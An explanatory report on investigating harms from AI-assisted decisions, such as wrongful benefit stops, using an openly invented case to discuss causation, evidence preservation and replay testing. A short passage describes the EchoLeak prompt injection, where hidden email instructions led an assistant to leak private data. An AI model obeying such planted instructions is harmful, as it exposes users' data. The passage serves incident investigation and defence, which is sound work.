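# Root-cause investigation of harm from AI-assisted decisions, and who should audit it

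## Decisions made with AI, the harms they cause and what counts as a cause

Root-cause investigation means working back from a harm to the conditions that produced it, so that someone can change them. When artificial intelligence is involved, the harm often follows from a decision that people made using software. For example, a caseworker stops a benefit after seeing a fraud score, or a doctor sends a patient home after software rates the patient as low risk. The fault may lie with the software, the data, the procedure, the people whose job was to check the output, or the managers who decided how much checking to require. An investigator has to find out which, and there is often more than one.

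An AI-assisted decision is one that a person or organisation is accountable for and that was made using a score, ranking, summary or recommendation from an AI system. In a fully automated decision, the output takes effect without anyone looking at the case, though the organisation is still accountable for the result. In an assisted decision, somebody had the authority to decide otherwise, so an investigator has to explain both why the system produced that output and why a person accepted it.

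A single procedure can include both decisions made by software and decisions made by a person. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), which is meant to help companies apply the European Union's AI law, gives the example of a recruitment system that discards qualified candidates because of their gender or ethnicity, while the employer pursues only the applications that pass. The software makes the decision to reject those candidates, and a person decides only on the ones who pass.

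People can also find it hard to use their formal authority to overrule a tool. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), a review of AI incidents for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes NarxCare, which gives American doctors and pharmacists a score for each patient's risk of misusing opioids. NarxCare's maker says that the score should inform decisions, not make them. But many states require prescribers to consult the program, and in some of them police can read the data without a warrant. Doctors who fear for their licences follow the score, and patients in real pain go without medication. An investigator who read only the manual would conclude that the doctors were free to overrule the score.

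An AI-assisted decision usually involves two organisations: the deployer, which uses the AI system to make decisions, and the provider, which built or supplied it. The same organisation can be both. The EU AI Act of 2024 uses both terms in much the same sense, though its definitions, given on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, also cover individuals.

### An invented case: Ms A's benefit

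The following case is invented. No such office, tool or claimant exists, and the figures are there only to make the reasoning concrete.

A benefits office uses an AI tool to score 10,000 claims a month for fraud. The tool flags 500 honest claims each month, and one of these was Ms A's. The income record showed her yearly bonus as monthly pay, so she appeared to earn far more than she had declared, and the tool scored her claim at 0.91 against a threshold of 0.80. Two caseworkers in turn confirmed the flag, each taking about four minutes and working from the same screen. A colleague had noted that the bonus was a one-off, but in a system that was not linked to that screen. Ms A's payments stopped before she could appeal, and she lost her flat.

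The office wrongly stops 55 claims a month, up from 30 before it had the tool. Because caseworkers already made this kind of mistake without software, the tool's flag on Ms A does not by itself establish that she would have kept her benefit without the tool. The figures also mean that at least 445 of the 500 honest claimants flagged each month keep their payments.

### Which harms count as incidents

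Whether anyone records Ms A's case, let alone investigates it, depends partly on what counts as an incident. The most widely borrowed definition comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an AI incident as an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems leads, directly or indirectly, to harm. The harm may be to health, to the running of critical infrastructure, to human rights or rights that the law protects, or to property, communities or the environment. The paper's notes widen this to include psychological harm, under health, and financial loss, under property.

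A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. The OECD classifies near misses as "AI hazards", events that could plausibly lead to an incident, rather than as incidents.

The AI Act defines "serious incident" but not "incident". A serious incident is an incident or malfunctioning that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; infringement of obligations under Union law that protect fundamental rights; or serious harm to property or the environment. It triggers the provider's duty to report, which starts on 2 December 2027 for uses such as access to essential services, according to Latvijas Banka's *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*. The Commission's draft guidance narrows the category further, as the right-hand column shows.

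| Event | OECD "AI incident" | AI Act "serious incident", read with the draft guidance |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong flag that a caseworker clears in time | No, a hazard | No |
| One person's financial loss | Yes, as harm to property | Only if serious |
| Infringement of one person's rights | Yes | No, unless it forms part of significant interference on a large scale |
| Disruption of critical infrastructure that operators can reverse | Yes | No |
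| Harm from a use of the system that nobody could have expected | Yes, misuse counts as use | No |
| Harm from a system that performs exactly as designed | Yes, as "use" | Doubtful |

The doubt in the last row arises because the European Commission describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in a system's performance. That description fits a misclassification, but it fits less well with what Hoffmann calls integration harm, where a system does what its makers intended but in an unsuitable setting. She found this pattern often enough among more than 200 incidents to make it one of six basic mechanisms, and she suspects that records based on press reports underrepresent it because it is less spectacular than misuse.

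Ms A's loss is clearly an incident in the OECD's sense, but it is hard to say whether it is one under the EU text. Under the draft guidance, assessors should consider how far damage to property affects a person's livelihood, which helps her case. But the guidance on property is mostly about physical things, with a minimum of 5% of the purchase price, and a stopped benefit does not fit it well. The fundamental-rights route requires large scale, which one claimant does not meet but 55 a month might. The answer then depends on whether the office's errors count as 55 incidents or one. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists how to count recurring failures among the questions that nobody has settled. The draft guidance does not help much. It gives a loan wrongly denied to one person as an example of indirect causation, though it is difficult to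 see how a single denied loan would meet its own test of scale.

For prevention, leaving out near misses is probably the more serious omission. The 445 or more honest claimants who keep their payments each month are evidence about the tool and records that failed Ms A, but neither definition counts their cases as incidents. By contrast, the EU's rules on medical devices count events that "might have led" to serious harm as serious incidents, along with those that did, as the Medical Device Coordination Group's *MDCG 2023-3* (2023) explains. The AI Incident Database, a non-profit collection that draws largely on press reports, also accepts near harm. But Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for tracking near misses in AI, although mature high-risk industries track them routinely.

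### What counts as a cause

The European Commission's draft uses the legal "but-for" test, under which an incident caused a harm if the harm in its concrete form would not have occurred, or probably would not have occurred, without the incident. The cause can be indirect, as when software misreads a medical image and a physician then chooses the wrong treatment. Hoffmann instead requires a direct link between the system's behaviour and the harm.

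A but-for test suits the question of whether a company must file a report, but it is less suited to prevention. The four-minute reviews may fail the test, because nobody can show that a longer look at the same screen would probably have saved Ms A's claim, yet they may well have made her more likely to lose it. Investigators therefore need the wider term "contributing factor", which means a condition without which the harm would have been less likely or less severe. The rule that payment stops before an appeal also counts. It had nothing to do with the mistaken finding, but it may have made the harm more severe, since Ms A might have kept her flat if the appeal had come first.

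A root cause is a contributing factor that someone can change to prevent a class of similar harms. A case usually has several. The wrong entry in Ms A's income record is a contributing factor, but correcting it helps only Ms A. If the office's way of recording income turns any one-off payment into monthly pay, that is a root cause, because changing it protects every claimant with an irregular income. The rule on appeals is another root cause, because the office could change it to limit the damage from any wrong finding.

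Identifying a root cause takes some judgement. Every cause has an earlier one, and the definition lets investigators stop at a cause that someone can act on. Two competent investigators might still stop at different causes.

A single point of reliance is a source, system or person that every safeguard in a decision depends on, so they all fail if it does. In Ms A's case, the most likely one is the income record, since an error there would have made both the score and the information both caseworkers saw wrong. Redundancy is a second safeguard that can catch an error because it does not share the first one's source of failure. The second caseworker appeared to provide redundancy but did not. The colleague's note could have provided it if anyone had been able to see it. Engineers use the term common-cause failure when several safeguards fail at the same time for the same reason. Hoffmann gives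 related advice on attacks against AI systems, saying that essential outputs should rest on a combination of readings, never on a single input.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other available evidence contradicts it. The AI Act, as quoted on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, names this bias and requires providers of high-risk systems to enable the people who oversee them to remain aware of it, especially where the system informs a human decision. A provider would therefore find it difficult to argue later that over-reliance was one of the "unexpected errors" by users that the draft guidance excludes.

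Ms A's caseworkers may not have shown automation bias, because the definition requires contrary evidence to be "available". The note that contradicted the score was not on their screen, and unless something else there should have made them doubt the flag, they had no contrary evidence to ignore.

### Why "the AI did it" and "human error" end an inquiry too early

The tool gave an honest claimant a score of 0.91, but it used a false income figure, and a more accurate model might have scored her just as high from the same figure. If the office blamed the AI and switched it off, the record would still be wrong and, judging by past figures, the office would go back to making 30 wrong stops a month.

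Finding a real fault in the software still leaves most questions about the cause of a harm open. Arkansas used an algorithm to set hours of home care for people with disabilities, and many of them lost hours although their health had not changed. Hoffmann reports that the software mishandled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy and got the calculation wrong for more than 19% of beneficiaries. In one sense, then, the AI caused the harm. But people had been complaining all along, and neither the state agency nor the vendor found the error until a lawsuit forced them to inspect the code. Correcting the formula for diabetes would not fix the agency's failure to investigate such complaints.

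"Human error" is inadequate as a root cause for a similar reason. If the office disciplines the two caseworkers, the next pair will work with the same screen. In the United Kingdom, the testing organisation ETS used voice recognition to detect people who sat English tests on behalf of visa applicants, and two members of staff had to agree before a flagged result became invalid. According to Hoffmann, the software flagged 97% of recordings over three years. The reviewers declared more than half of those tests invalid and the others questionable, and the government cancelled thousands of visas. One can blame the reviewers, but only someone who saw the total would notice that the flag rate was absurd, and evidently nobody had the task of looking at it. Hoffmann also cites a US road-safety investigation that found many crashes in which driver-assistance software handed control back less than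 a second before impact, which is driver error only in the most formal sense.

The label "automation bias" can end an inquiry just as "human error" does, if it locates the problem in the reviewer's thinking. The legal study *Automation bias in the AI Act* makes the related criticism that the Act concentrates on what providers must do and so does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. Design includes a screen that shows the score and hides the note, while context includes the four minutes allowed per case, which the deployer usually sets.

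Managers disagree about whom to blame. Entrepreneur's *Who's at Fault When AI Makes a Serious Mistake?* reports a survey of more than 1,000 business leaders by researchers at the Wharton School. About a quarter held the employee who used the tool responsible for a consequential error, another quarter blamed that employee's manager, and a similar share blamed the company's risk team. Around 10% blamed the vendor, and about as many were unsure. But an office could blame any of these parties without learning that the note and the screen were not linked.

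### Safety investigation, audit and legal inquiry

Much of the confusion comes from expecting one inquiry to serve three purposes. A safety investigation is meant to prevent recurrence and is kept separate from findings of blame or liability. This separation matters because a caseworker who expects a disciplinary hearing has good reason not to explain how reviews really get done in four minutes. In Ms A's case, safety investigators would ask why two checks missed the same error and what would stop it from happening to the next claimant.

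An audit examines a system or organisation against stated criteria, before or after a harm, and its value depends heavily on those criteria. If the benefits office's standard requires two caseworkers to confirm every flag, an auditor who tests for that will find full compliance in Ms A's file. ETS, which had two reviewers, could have passed a similar audit.

A legal inquiry determines whether someone broke the law, who is liable and what remedy the injured person should have. It is the only one of the three that could order the office to compensate Ms A. It may also uncover facts that no one else could obtain, as the Arkansas lawsuit did. But a court has to decide the dispute before it, and it can do that without examining the other 54 claims that month.

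## Opening the case and securing the evidence

All three kinds of inquiry need records from the time of the decision, and some disappear within weeks. They can be lost when a provider updates the model, a database overwrites an old value, or an employee corrects the entry that caused the problem. An investigator therefore has to decide early how much to collect and copy it before anyone fixes anything.

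### One event or a pattern

Ms A's appeal concerns a single claim. An investigator could find the wrong income figure in her file, but could not tell from it whether the office's system also counts other people's one-off payments as monthly pay. Exponent (2026), an engineering consultancy that investigates failures, asks whether a failure is isolated or systemic as part of defining the problem.

In the first few days nobody can answer that question, so it makes sense to preserve widely and analyse later, because the office can delete unneeded copies but cannot recreate a lost log. A reasonable starting scope is all 10,000 claims that the tool scored in the month of Ms A's decision, with the reviewers' decisions and any appeals. It should also include the cases of honest claimants whose flags a caseworker cleared, because somebody in those cases had the information or the time to catch the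 mistake.

The office also needs files from before it had the tool. Without them, nobody can check whether the tool caused the rise in wrong stops or the office just handled more claims. They are probably also the first files due for deletion. A consultancy's guide on Mondaq, a site that carries professional advice, suggests asking at the start when the system came into use, how it has changed, which services it covers and who maintained it. The office can use the answers to work out how far back the files need to go.

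Complaints are also worth collecting. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative-AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

### Copying the system before repairing it

Meanwhile the office has to stop harming people, but the obvious fixes destroy evidence. If staff correct Ms A's income record or raise the tool's threshold, nobody can later see what information the tool and the caseworkers had. The office can probably preserve the most evidence by putting payment stops on hold and leaving the tool and the records unchanged. Staff can restart Ms A's payments by hand. If they must correct her record, they should first copy the old entry and its edit history.

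Under the AI Act, a provider that has reported a serious incident must investigate without delay, but it must inform the authorities before altering the system in any way that might affect a later evaluation of the causes (European Commission, *Article 73*). The rule does not require their permission. It extends to a deployer such as the benefits office only if the deployer has identified a serious incident and cannot reach the provider (European Commission, *Article 26*).

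The Mondaq guide lists what to consider preserving:

- the source code, and the computing environment with its configuration files
- the reference data, with a history of its updates
- historical inputs and outputs
- technical documents and records of changes
- the results of earlier tests and calibration

Reference data means the tables a system looks things up in, such as a list of pay codes. Investigators need the update history because the table may have treated a bonus differently when the tool scored Ms A than it does today. They also need the exact model version and the threshold, here 0.80. If the system uses a language model, they need the prompts and any documents it retrieved.

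Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, propose an order for collecting this evidence. They adapt the "order of volatility", an established practice in digital forensics of collecting the shortest-lived evidence first. Their list starts with the memory of the processors that run the model, then the full input assembled for a single request, then data in transit. Logs, document stores and records of an agent's actions follow, and the model's weights and training data come last. In practice, investigators can obtain the items at the top of the list only if someone was recording them before the incident. In Ms A's case, it would be sensible to collect the live income record and the logs first, then the model files, then the training data.

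*FALC* (Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of the traces that AI systems leave, recommends starting with policies, audit results and version histories, and treating the model itself as a last resort, because no reliable method exists for analysing it. This advice is about where to begin the analysis, so an investigator can follow it and still copy the perishable items first.

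Each copy needs a hash, a short code computed from the file's contents. If anyone changes the file, its hash will no longer match the one recorded at collection. The hash and a record of who handled the copy and when can together show that the evidence has not changed since collection, but not that the file was complete or accurate before then.

### What the caseworkers had in front of them

The tool's log may record that a caseworker confirmed the flag, but not what information she had when she did. Investigators need to see the screen as it looked that day, using a caseworker's permissions, because an administrator's account may display more. They need the times at which each caseworker opened and closed the claim, because "about four minutes" could include time spent waiting for a page to load. They also need the daily targets, the length of the queue, the training materials and any record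 of what happened to caseworkers who often rejected flags.

An article from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says the evidence of human oversight is a named reviewer, that person's authority to decide, the trigger for stepping in, the escalation route and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally. It warns that teams often point to an organisational chart as proof instead.

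The law may not require a benefits tool to record which caseworker looked at Ms A's claim. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, high-risk systems must be able to record events automatically. The article sets minimum contents for these logs only for remote biometric identification, where the log must identify the people who verified a result.

Some evidence suggests that these ordinary records matter. Staeves and colleagues tested their catalogue on the public file of the US investigation into a crash in which an Uber test car, driving itself with a safety driver on board, hit a pedestrian. They found 30 AI-related items in the file and classed 26 of them as governance and quality assurance, including the drivers' training, shifts, fatigue policy and phone policy. Only four recorded the system's inputs or outputs during use. This is a single case that they chose themselves,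 and their governance category is broad enough to include technical documentation.

### A timeline with three dates for each fact

A complete file can mislead because it puts facts that different people learned at different times side by side. A reader who sees the colleague's note next to the score will wonder how the caseworkers could have missed it. To avoid this, a timeline should give three dates for each fact: when it became true, when someone recorded it, and when it reached the person deciding. The dates below, like the rest of the case, are invented.

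| Fact | Became true | Recorded | Reached the caseworkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ms A received her yearly bonus | 31 March | 4 April, as monthly pay | 12 May, in the wrong form |
| The bonus was a one-off | 31 March | 20 April, in a colleague's note | Never |
| The tool scored her claim at 0.91 | 11 May | 11 May | 12 May |
| She lost her flat | 3 August | 20 August, in her appeal papers | Never |

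The note was 22 days old when the caseworkers confirmed the flag, so the office had the correct information but failed to get it to them. If the colleague had written the note on 14 May, linking the two systems would not have helped, and investigators would need to ask why the office learned the fact so late. The last row points to a separate problem, which is that the caseworkers never find out the consequences of their mistakes and so have little chance to learn from them.

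Recorded dates need checking. A database may show when someone last saved an entry, possibly months after it was created, and a system that imports data overnight may stamp a whole batch with the same time. Sidhu and colleagues point out that the European Commission's incident reporting template asks for start, end and detection dates without defining them. The "end" could therefore mean the day someone fixed the system or the day the harm stopped. One remedy they mention, marking each date as known, estimated or unknown, would suit any timeline.

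*Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a forensic study of an AI agent called OpenClaw, found it highly relevant to establish what information the language model had at each moment. Across repeated runs, configuration files and folder structures stayed the same, but the model's reasoning and choice of tools varied.

### Matching records to possible causes

Investigators can rarely collect every record, so they need a way to decide which ones matter. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) offers one for agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by using tools such as a browser or a payment account. It sorts possible causes into three types and links each to the records that could test it. In the table, the system prompt is the developer's standing instructions to the model, and scaffolding is the code that connects the model to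 its users and tools.

| Type of cause | Examples | Records that help to test it |
|---|---|---|
| System factor | Poor training data, a badly worded system prompt, faulty scaffolding | System prompts, scaffolding logs, technical documents, change logs |
| Contextual factor | A vague request, a broken tool, a web page containing hidden instructions | User prompts, outside information the agent received, tool versions, access and errors |
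| Cognitive error | Overlooking an input, misinterpreting it, choosing a poor course of action, carrying it out wrongly | Reasoning traces, responses and actions |

Reasoning traces (the intermediate text some models produce before answering), the agent's actions and the timestamps can all provide evidence about all three types. "Cognitive error" here means a visible flaw in what the agent does, and the term does not imply that agents think as people do. Such errors come last in the causal chain and arise from the system and its context, so an investigator who finds one still has to look for earlier causes.

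Ezell and colleagues illustrate the need for records with EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers found and Microsoft then fixed. An email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal private data. Public information indicates that the scaffolding did not filter out the email. But it does not show whether the model failed to distinguish the hidden commands from the user's requests, or identified them as malicious and complied anyway. These two faults might need different repairs. To determine which one occurred, investigators would need the ingested email, intermediate prompts and reasoning traces.

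Even then, reasoning traces are imperfect evidence. Ezell and colleagues note that a trace does not always match how the model reached its output. The OpenClaw study also describes a trend during 2025 towards encrypting the full trace and showing users only a summary.

Under the framework, an incident report should give the exact model and system version, non-sensitive settings, basic facts about the tools and redacted logs. Developers and deployers should keep the complete logs, the change history and the details of each interaction with a tool in case investigators ask for them.

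The framework needs adapting for Ms A's case. A scoring tool may not produce a reasoning trace, and the framework has no category for a human reviewer with four minutes per claim. But its method still works well here. For each suspected cause, investigators name the record that could confirm it or rule it out. For example, they need the input the tool actually received to check whether it misread a correct income figure, and the record's edit history to check whether the figure was already wrong.

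### Building a sandbox copy and checking it

A sandbox is a working copy of the system, cut off from real cases, in which investigators can run tests without stopping anyone's benefit. It lets them do counterfactual replay, which means changing one element to see whether the output changes. The Mondaq guide notes that many organisations already have a test environment that investigators can clone. Investigators then load the preserved model version, settings and reference data into the clone as they stood on the day of the decision.

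The copy is only useful if it behaves like the original. To check this, investigators feed it historical inputs and compare its outputs with the historical ones. The consultancy behind the guide says it spent a significant period calibrating an algorithm this way in one high-profile regulatory investigation, to prove to the regulator that the copy was faithful. If a team adjusts the copy until it matches a set of old cases, those cases can no longer serve as a test, so the team should set some aside before it starts adjusting.

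An overall match rate can also mislead. A copy of the benefits tool that failed to flag the 500 honest claimants flagged by the original, but matched it on every other claim, would still agree with it on 95% of the 10,000 claims. Investigators should therefore test flagged claims separately, and a modest sample can be enough. If the copy disagreed with the original on 1% of flagged claims, the chance of finding no disagreement in 300 drawn at random would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so finding none would be fairly good evidence that the true rate is below 1%. The copy must also return 0.91 for Ms A when given the original, uncorrected income figure.

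Investigators can fairly expect an exact match from a conventional scoring tool, but not always from a language model. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) explains that models hosted by a provider can give varying outputs even at "temperature 0", the setting meant to remove randomness. The causes include arithmetic rounding and the way providers batch requests. Its software therefore reports how often the replayed action matches the original, without claiming that the run is reproducible. A model running locally with a fixed random seed, handling one request at a time, did replay exactly.

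*The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes another approach, which is to record every response from the model and its tools and serve those recordings during the replay. This faithfully reconstructs what happened. But once an investigator changes the income figure, the request no longer matches the recording, and only a live model can supply the new answer.

### How evidence gets lost or distorted

Logs can be unreliable even when they survive. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) reports that its own test program rewrote the logs of cases where the agent's decision had varied and left the tool outputs empty, so no one could tell from those records whether the evidence supported the decisions. When the program could not read a decision in the model's text, it entered a default label, such as "investigate", without marking it as a default. The benefits office should check its own system for similar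 problems. If the system marks a claim as "confirmed" when a caseworker's session times out, the second review of Ms A's claim may never have taken place.

Providers can also change a model without telling anyone. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) monitored 189 access points to language models hourly for more than four months, comparing the probabilities the models gave to possible next words. It identified 37 suspected changes across seven providers, 34 of them in models whose weights are public, where users might expect more stability. When asked about suspected changes, two providers, Lambda and Nebius AI, said they could not share details. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a cheaper method, which repeatedly sends the model inputs whose answers shift after even a tiny change to it.

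Such monitoring helps only if it was running before the harm. Dehghantanha and Homayoun say that the field lacks "model version attestation", a verifiable, dated link between an output and the exact model, settings and data that produced it. Without it, an outside investigator may test a newer model and be unable to tell. A deployer can reduce this risk cheaply by running the same test cases every week and keeping the dated results.

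The provider holds much of the evidence. A deployer usually has the logs, prompts and settings but not the model, and an outside regulator may start with only inputs and outputs. Dehghantanha and Homayoun illustrate this with a hypothetical AI financial adviser that steers clients towards a fraudulent product. The provider can trace the behaviour to corrupted training examples. The deployer can show that a suspect entry in its document store does not reproduce the behaviour by itself. The regulator can show only that the system behaves harmfully, and by then the provider has updated the model.

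The office should therefore write to its provider on the first day, asking it to keep the model version and all related logs. An investigator's legal powers determine whether they can force a provider to comply. Other companies may also hold useful evidence. Staeves and colleagues point out that usage and billing records may be the only evidence left when investigators cannot access the model.

Privacy rules and contracts limit how long anyone keeps records. According to Ezell and colleagues, as of May 2025 Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and both Anthropic and OpenAI offered approved customers agreements under which the companies stored nothing. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly on data protection,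 provides otherwise. Even if that duty already applied to Ms A's office, the office could delete the log of 11 May in mid-November. She lost her flat in August, and if she complained to an outside body in December, the log might already be gone.

Ezell and colleagues suggest a standard retention period that companies extend when an investigation needs it. For the benefits office, that would mean suspending deletion for the claims in scope, restricting access to the copies and setting a date for destroying them. Keeping everything indefinitely would be a poor choice because the files contain the financial details of thousands of people who have no part in the dispute. Sidhu and colleagues cite research showing that attackers can still recover sensitive information after names are removed.

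### Evidence checklist for Ms A's case

The most perishable items come first.

| Evidence to secure | Who holds it | How it could disappear | What it could settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ms A's income record, with its edit history | Office | Staff correct the entry | When and how the bonus became monthly pay |
| Income records of other claimants with one-off payments | Office | Routine corrections | Whether the error is isolated or a pattern |
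| The tool's log for her claim: input, score of 0.91, threshold of 0.80, time | Office or provider | Deletion or overwriting | Whether the tool received the wrong figure |
| Model version, settings and pay-code tables, with update history | Mostly provider | An unannounced update | Whether a sandbox copy is faithful |
| Each caseworker's screen, opened with that person's permissions | Office | A redesign | Whether anything visible contradicted the flag |
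| Opening and closing times, and how the system records a timeout | Office | Log deletion | Whether both reviews really took place |
| The colleague's note, with its creation date | Office, in the unlinked system | Later edits | Whether the office had the correct fact in time |
| Accounts from both caseworkers and the colleague | The people themselves | Fading memory, staff leaving | How reviews work in practice |
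| Targets, queue lengths, training and review rules in force in May | Managers | New versions replace old ones | Why a review took four minutes |
| All 10,000 claims from that month, with decisions and appeals, and comparable months before the tool | Office | Scheduled deletion | Whether the tool explains the rise from 30 to 55 wrong stops |
| Earlier tests, audits, complaints and change records | Office and provider | Poor filing, expired contracts | Whether anyone already knew of the problem |
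| Dates of the payment stop, the appeal and the loss of the flat | Office, Ms A and her landlord | Papers lost in the move | Whether stopping payment before the appeal made the harm worse |

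## Testing whether the AI contributed to the harm

Once investigators have a faithful copy of the tool, they can ask whether Ms A would have kept her benefit if one thing had been different. This is hard to answer because a harm can have two causes, each sufficient on its own, and rerunning the software can't show what a caseworker would have done.

### The but-for test and where it fails

The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025) explains that a claimant in a civil case normally has to pass the but-for test on the balance of probabilities, which means showing a more than 50% chance that the harm would not have happened without the defendant's act. The Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, thinks AI could make this harder. If nobody knows why a system produced an output, it may be hard to prove that better training or more careful deployment would have avoided the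 harm.

By contrast, the law firm Burges Salmon's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong* reports that a statement drafted by lawyers for the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, finds no particular difficulty in applying the test to AI in general. Replay supports that view up to a point. If investigators correct an input and the score falls, they know that the input mattered, even if they cannot explain how the model arrived at either score. The Law Commission's concern is much more serious when investigators have no working copy of the system.

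The but-for test has another weakness, unrelated to AI, when either of two events would have caused the harm alone. Suppose a mailing contractor had also recorded Ms A's address wrongly, and the office stops payment whenever a letter comes back undelivered. Without the tool's flag, the returned letter would still have stopped her payments, and with the correct address, the flag would still have stopped them. The test therefore clears both the flag and the wrong address, although Ms A would have kept her benefit if neither had happened.

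The alternative is to ask whether each cause materially contributed to the harm. Deka Chambers' *You could be liable for not using AI* (2026), a barristers' summary of the taskforce's statement, explains that a court can hold a party responsible on this basis even if its negligence alone was not a but-for cause. The principle applies only where there are several wrongdoers and the damage would not have occurred without their combined actions. The law firm Mills & Reeve describes it as covering harm that would have occurred "in any event", which must mean even without any one of the wrongdoers.

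The tool's provider and the mailing contractor could both be liable under this principle if both had been negligent. But if the letter had come back because Ms A moved and forgot to tell the office, there might be only one wrongdoer, and the principle would not apply.

An investigator who aims to prevent harm can go further, but has to use the idea of a contributing factor carefully. Removing the flag would not have made Ms A's loss less likely, because the letter would have stopped her payments anyway. But it would protect a later claimant whose address is correct. It therefore makes sense to judge contributing factors across a class of similar cases, and to test changes in pairs as well as one at a time.

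### Replaying the decision with one element changed

Counterfactual replay applies the but-for test to software by rerunning it with one element changed and everything else as it was on 11 May. The Mondaq guide lists five places where a problem can occur: the input data, the reference data, the configuration, the algorithm and its outputs. The results below are invented, like the rest of the case.

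| Element | What investigators change | Result | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 0.91, flagged | The copy reproduces the original score |
| Input record | Enter the bonus as a yearly payment | 0.35, not flagged | The wrong entry triggered the flag |
| Reference data | Use the pay-code table from before its last update | 0.91, flagged | The update made no difference to her |
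| Configuration | Raise the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 | 0.91, flagged | A somewhat higher threshold would not have helped her |
| Model | Use an independently built model on the original record | 0.88, flagged | Another model makes the same mistake from the same figure |
| Display | Show the colleague's note beside the score | 0.91, flagged | Only a test with caseworkers can show whether it matters |

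The fall from 0.91 to 0.35 is strong evidence that the income record triggered the flag. It doesn't show why the human checks missed the error, or whether a caseworker without the tool would have stopped the claim anyway.

Investigators can also run the reverse test. They take honest claimants with accurate records, enter each one's yearly bonus as monthly pay, and count how many scores rise above 0.80. If most do, the error is usually enough to get an honest person flagged. If only Ms A's score rises that far, something else in her file must have combined with the error.

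The configuration test needs some restraint, because a threshold set just above any claimant's score would spare that claimant. A threshold of 0.92 would have spared Ms A, so the threshold of 0.80 is formally a but-for cause of her flag. It is more useful to ask whether the office had good reason at the time to choose a different threshold, and how that threshold would have affected the other 9,999 claims.

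Mondaq calls the independently built model in the table a challenger model. It is expensive to build, and the guide suggests it mainly for very complex algorithms. Reading the code line by line may reveal more in this case, particularly about how the tool handles unexpected values. A developer could have programmed it to check a sudden large rise in monthly pay before scoring the claim. If the code has no such check, the model is partly responsible for the harm, even though it processed the figure as designed.

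The office needs to test the display with people. Caseworkers could review Ms A's claim, mixed in with ordinary ones, under the usual time limit. Each would be randomly assigned to see the original screen, the screen with the note added, or the screen without the score. Caseworkers who have heard about Ms A should not take part, because they would probably check the claim more carefully than her reviewers did.

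Two faults can also hide each other. Suppose the pay-code table had also turned yearly bonuses into monthly pay. Correcting either the record or the table alone would then leave the score at 0.91. An investigator who corrected one at a time would wrongly rule out both, just as the but-for test ruled out the flag and the returned letter.

After finding a fault, investigators still have to work out how often it mattered. Mondaq recommends a lookback, in which they run historical inputs through a corrected version of the system and compare the new outputs with the old ones. The benefits office could correct every one-off payment in that month's 10,000 claims, rerun the tool and count the flags that disappear. That count would not show how many people would have kept their benefit.

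### When the output varies between runs

Replaying a language model once proves little because its output can vary. Suppose the office also uses a language model to summarise files for caseworkers, and its summary of Ms A's file wrongly said that she had concealed income. Investigators run the model 100 times on the original file and 100 times on a copy with the income entry corrected. The model makes this mistake in 34 runs on the original and 2 on the corrected copy.

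The excess fraction is the share of wrong summaries beyond what one would expect with the correct entry:

(0.34 − 0.02) / 0.34 ≈ 0.94

Of every 34 wrong summaries, about 2 would probably have occurred anyway and 32 are attributable to the wrong entry. It is tempting to conclude that there is a 94% probability that the entry caused the mistake in the summary that the caseworkers actually read. That is correct under three assumptions:

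- The test runs match the original run in everything that affects the output, including the model version, settings and prompt, and the two files differ only in the corrected entry.
- "Wrong" means the same mistake in every run, and the people judging the summaries do not know which file each one came from.
- The wrong entry never prevents a mistake, so any run that would go wrong on the corrected file would also go wrong on the original.

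The third assumption is the least obvious, and its failure would do the least damage because 94% would then be a minimum. For example, if chance operates separately in each run, a run on the corrected file would have avoided the mistake 98% of the time, whatever happened on the original file. The other two assumptions matter more. If the provider has since updated the model, the calculation may describe a system that Ms A's caseworkers never used.

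The figure is also less precise than it looks, because it depends on only two wrong summaries from the corrected file. With 100 runs on each file, a standard 95% confidence interval for the excess fraction is about 76% to 99%. With 1,000 runs on each and the same proportions, it would narrow to between 91% and 96%. Further runs are cheap, so investigators have little reason to stop at 100.

The analysis so far covers only the summary, not the caseworker's decision. Suppose that caseworkers would have stopped a fifth of the claims they stop after reading a wrong summary even if the summary had been accurate. If that proportion is the same whatever made the summary wrong, the probability that correcting the record would have saved the claim is about 0.94 × 0.80, or 75%. The 0.94 comes from the replay, but the 0.80 could come only from a test with caseworkers.

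### Harm that is visible only in the totals

If nothing else changed at the benefits office when wrong stops rose from 30 to 55 a month, 25 of the 55 are attributable to the tool. These totals don't show which 25 claimants those are.

This result depends heavily on nothing else having changed. If the office used to handle 8,000 claims a month and now handles 10,000, its old error rate would produce 37.5 wrong stops, leaving only 17.5 to explain. The office might also have changed its rules or lost experienced staff. More claimants might be appealing, so the office now discovers mistakes it used to miss. Investigators can check some of this by comparing the office with a similar one that never adopted the tool.

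If the figures came from only one month before the tool and one month after, ordinary variation means the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 43. This is a good reason to use several months on each side.

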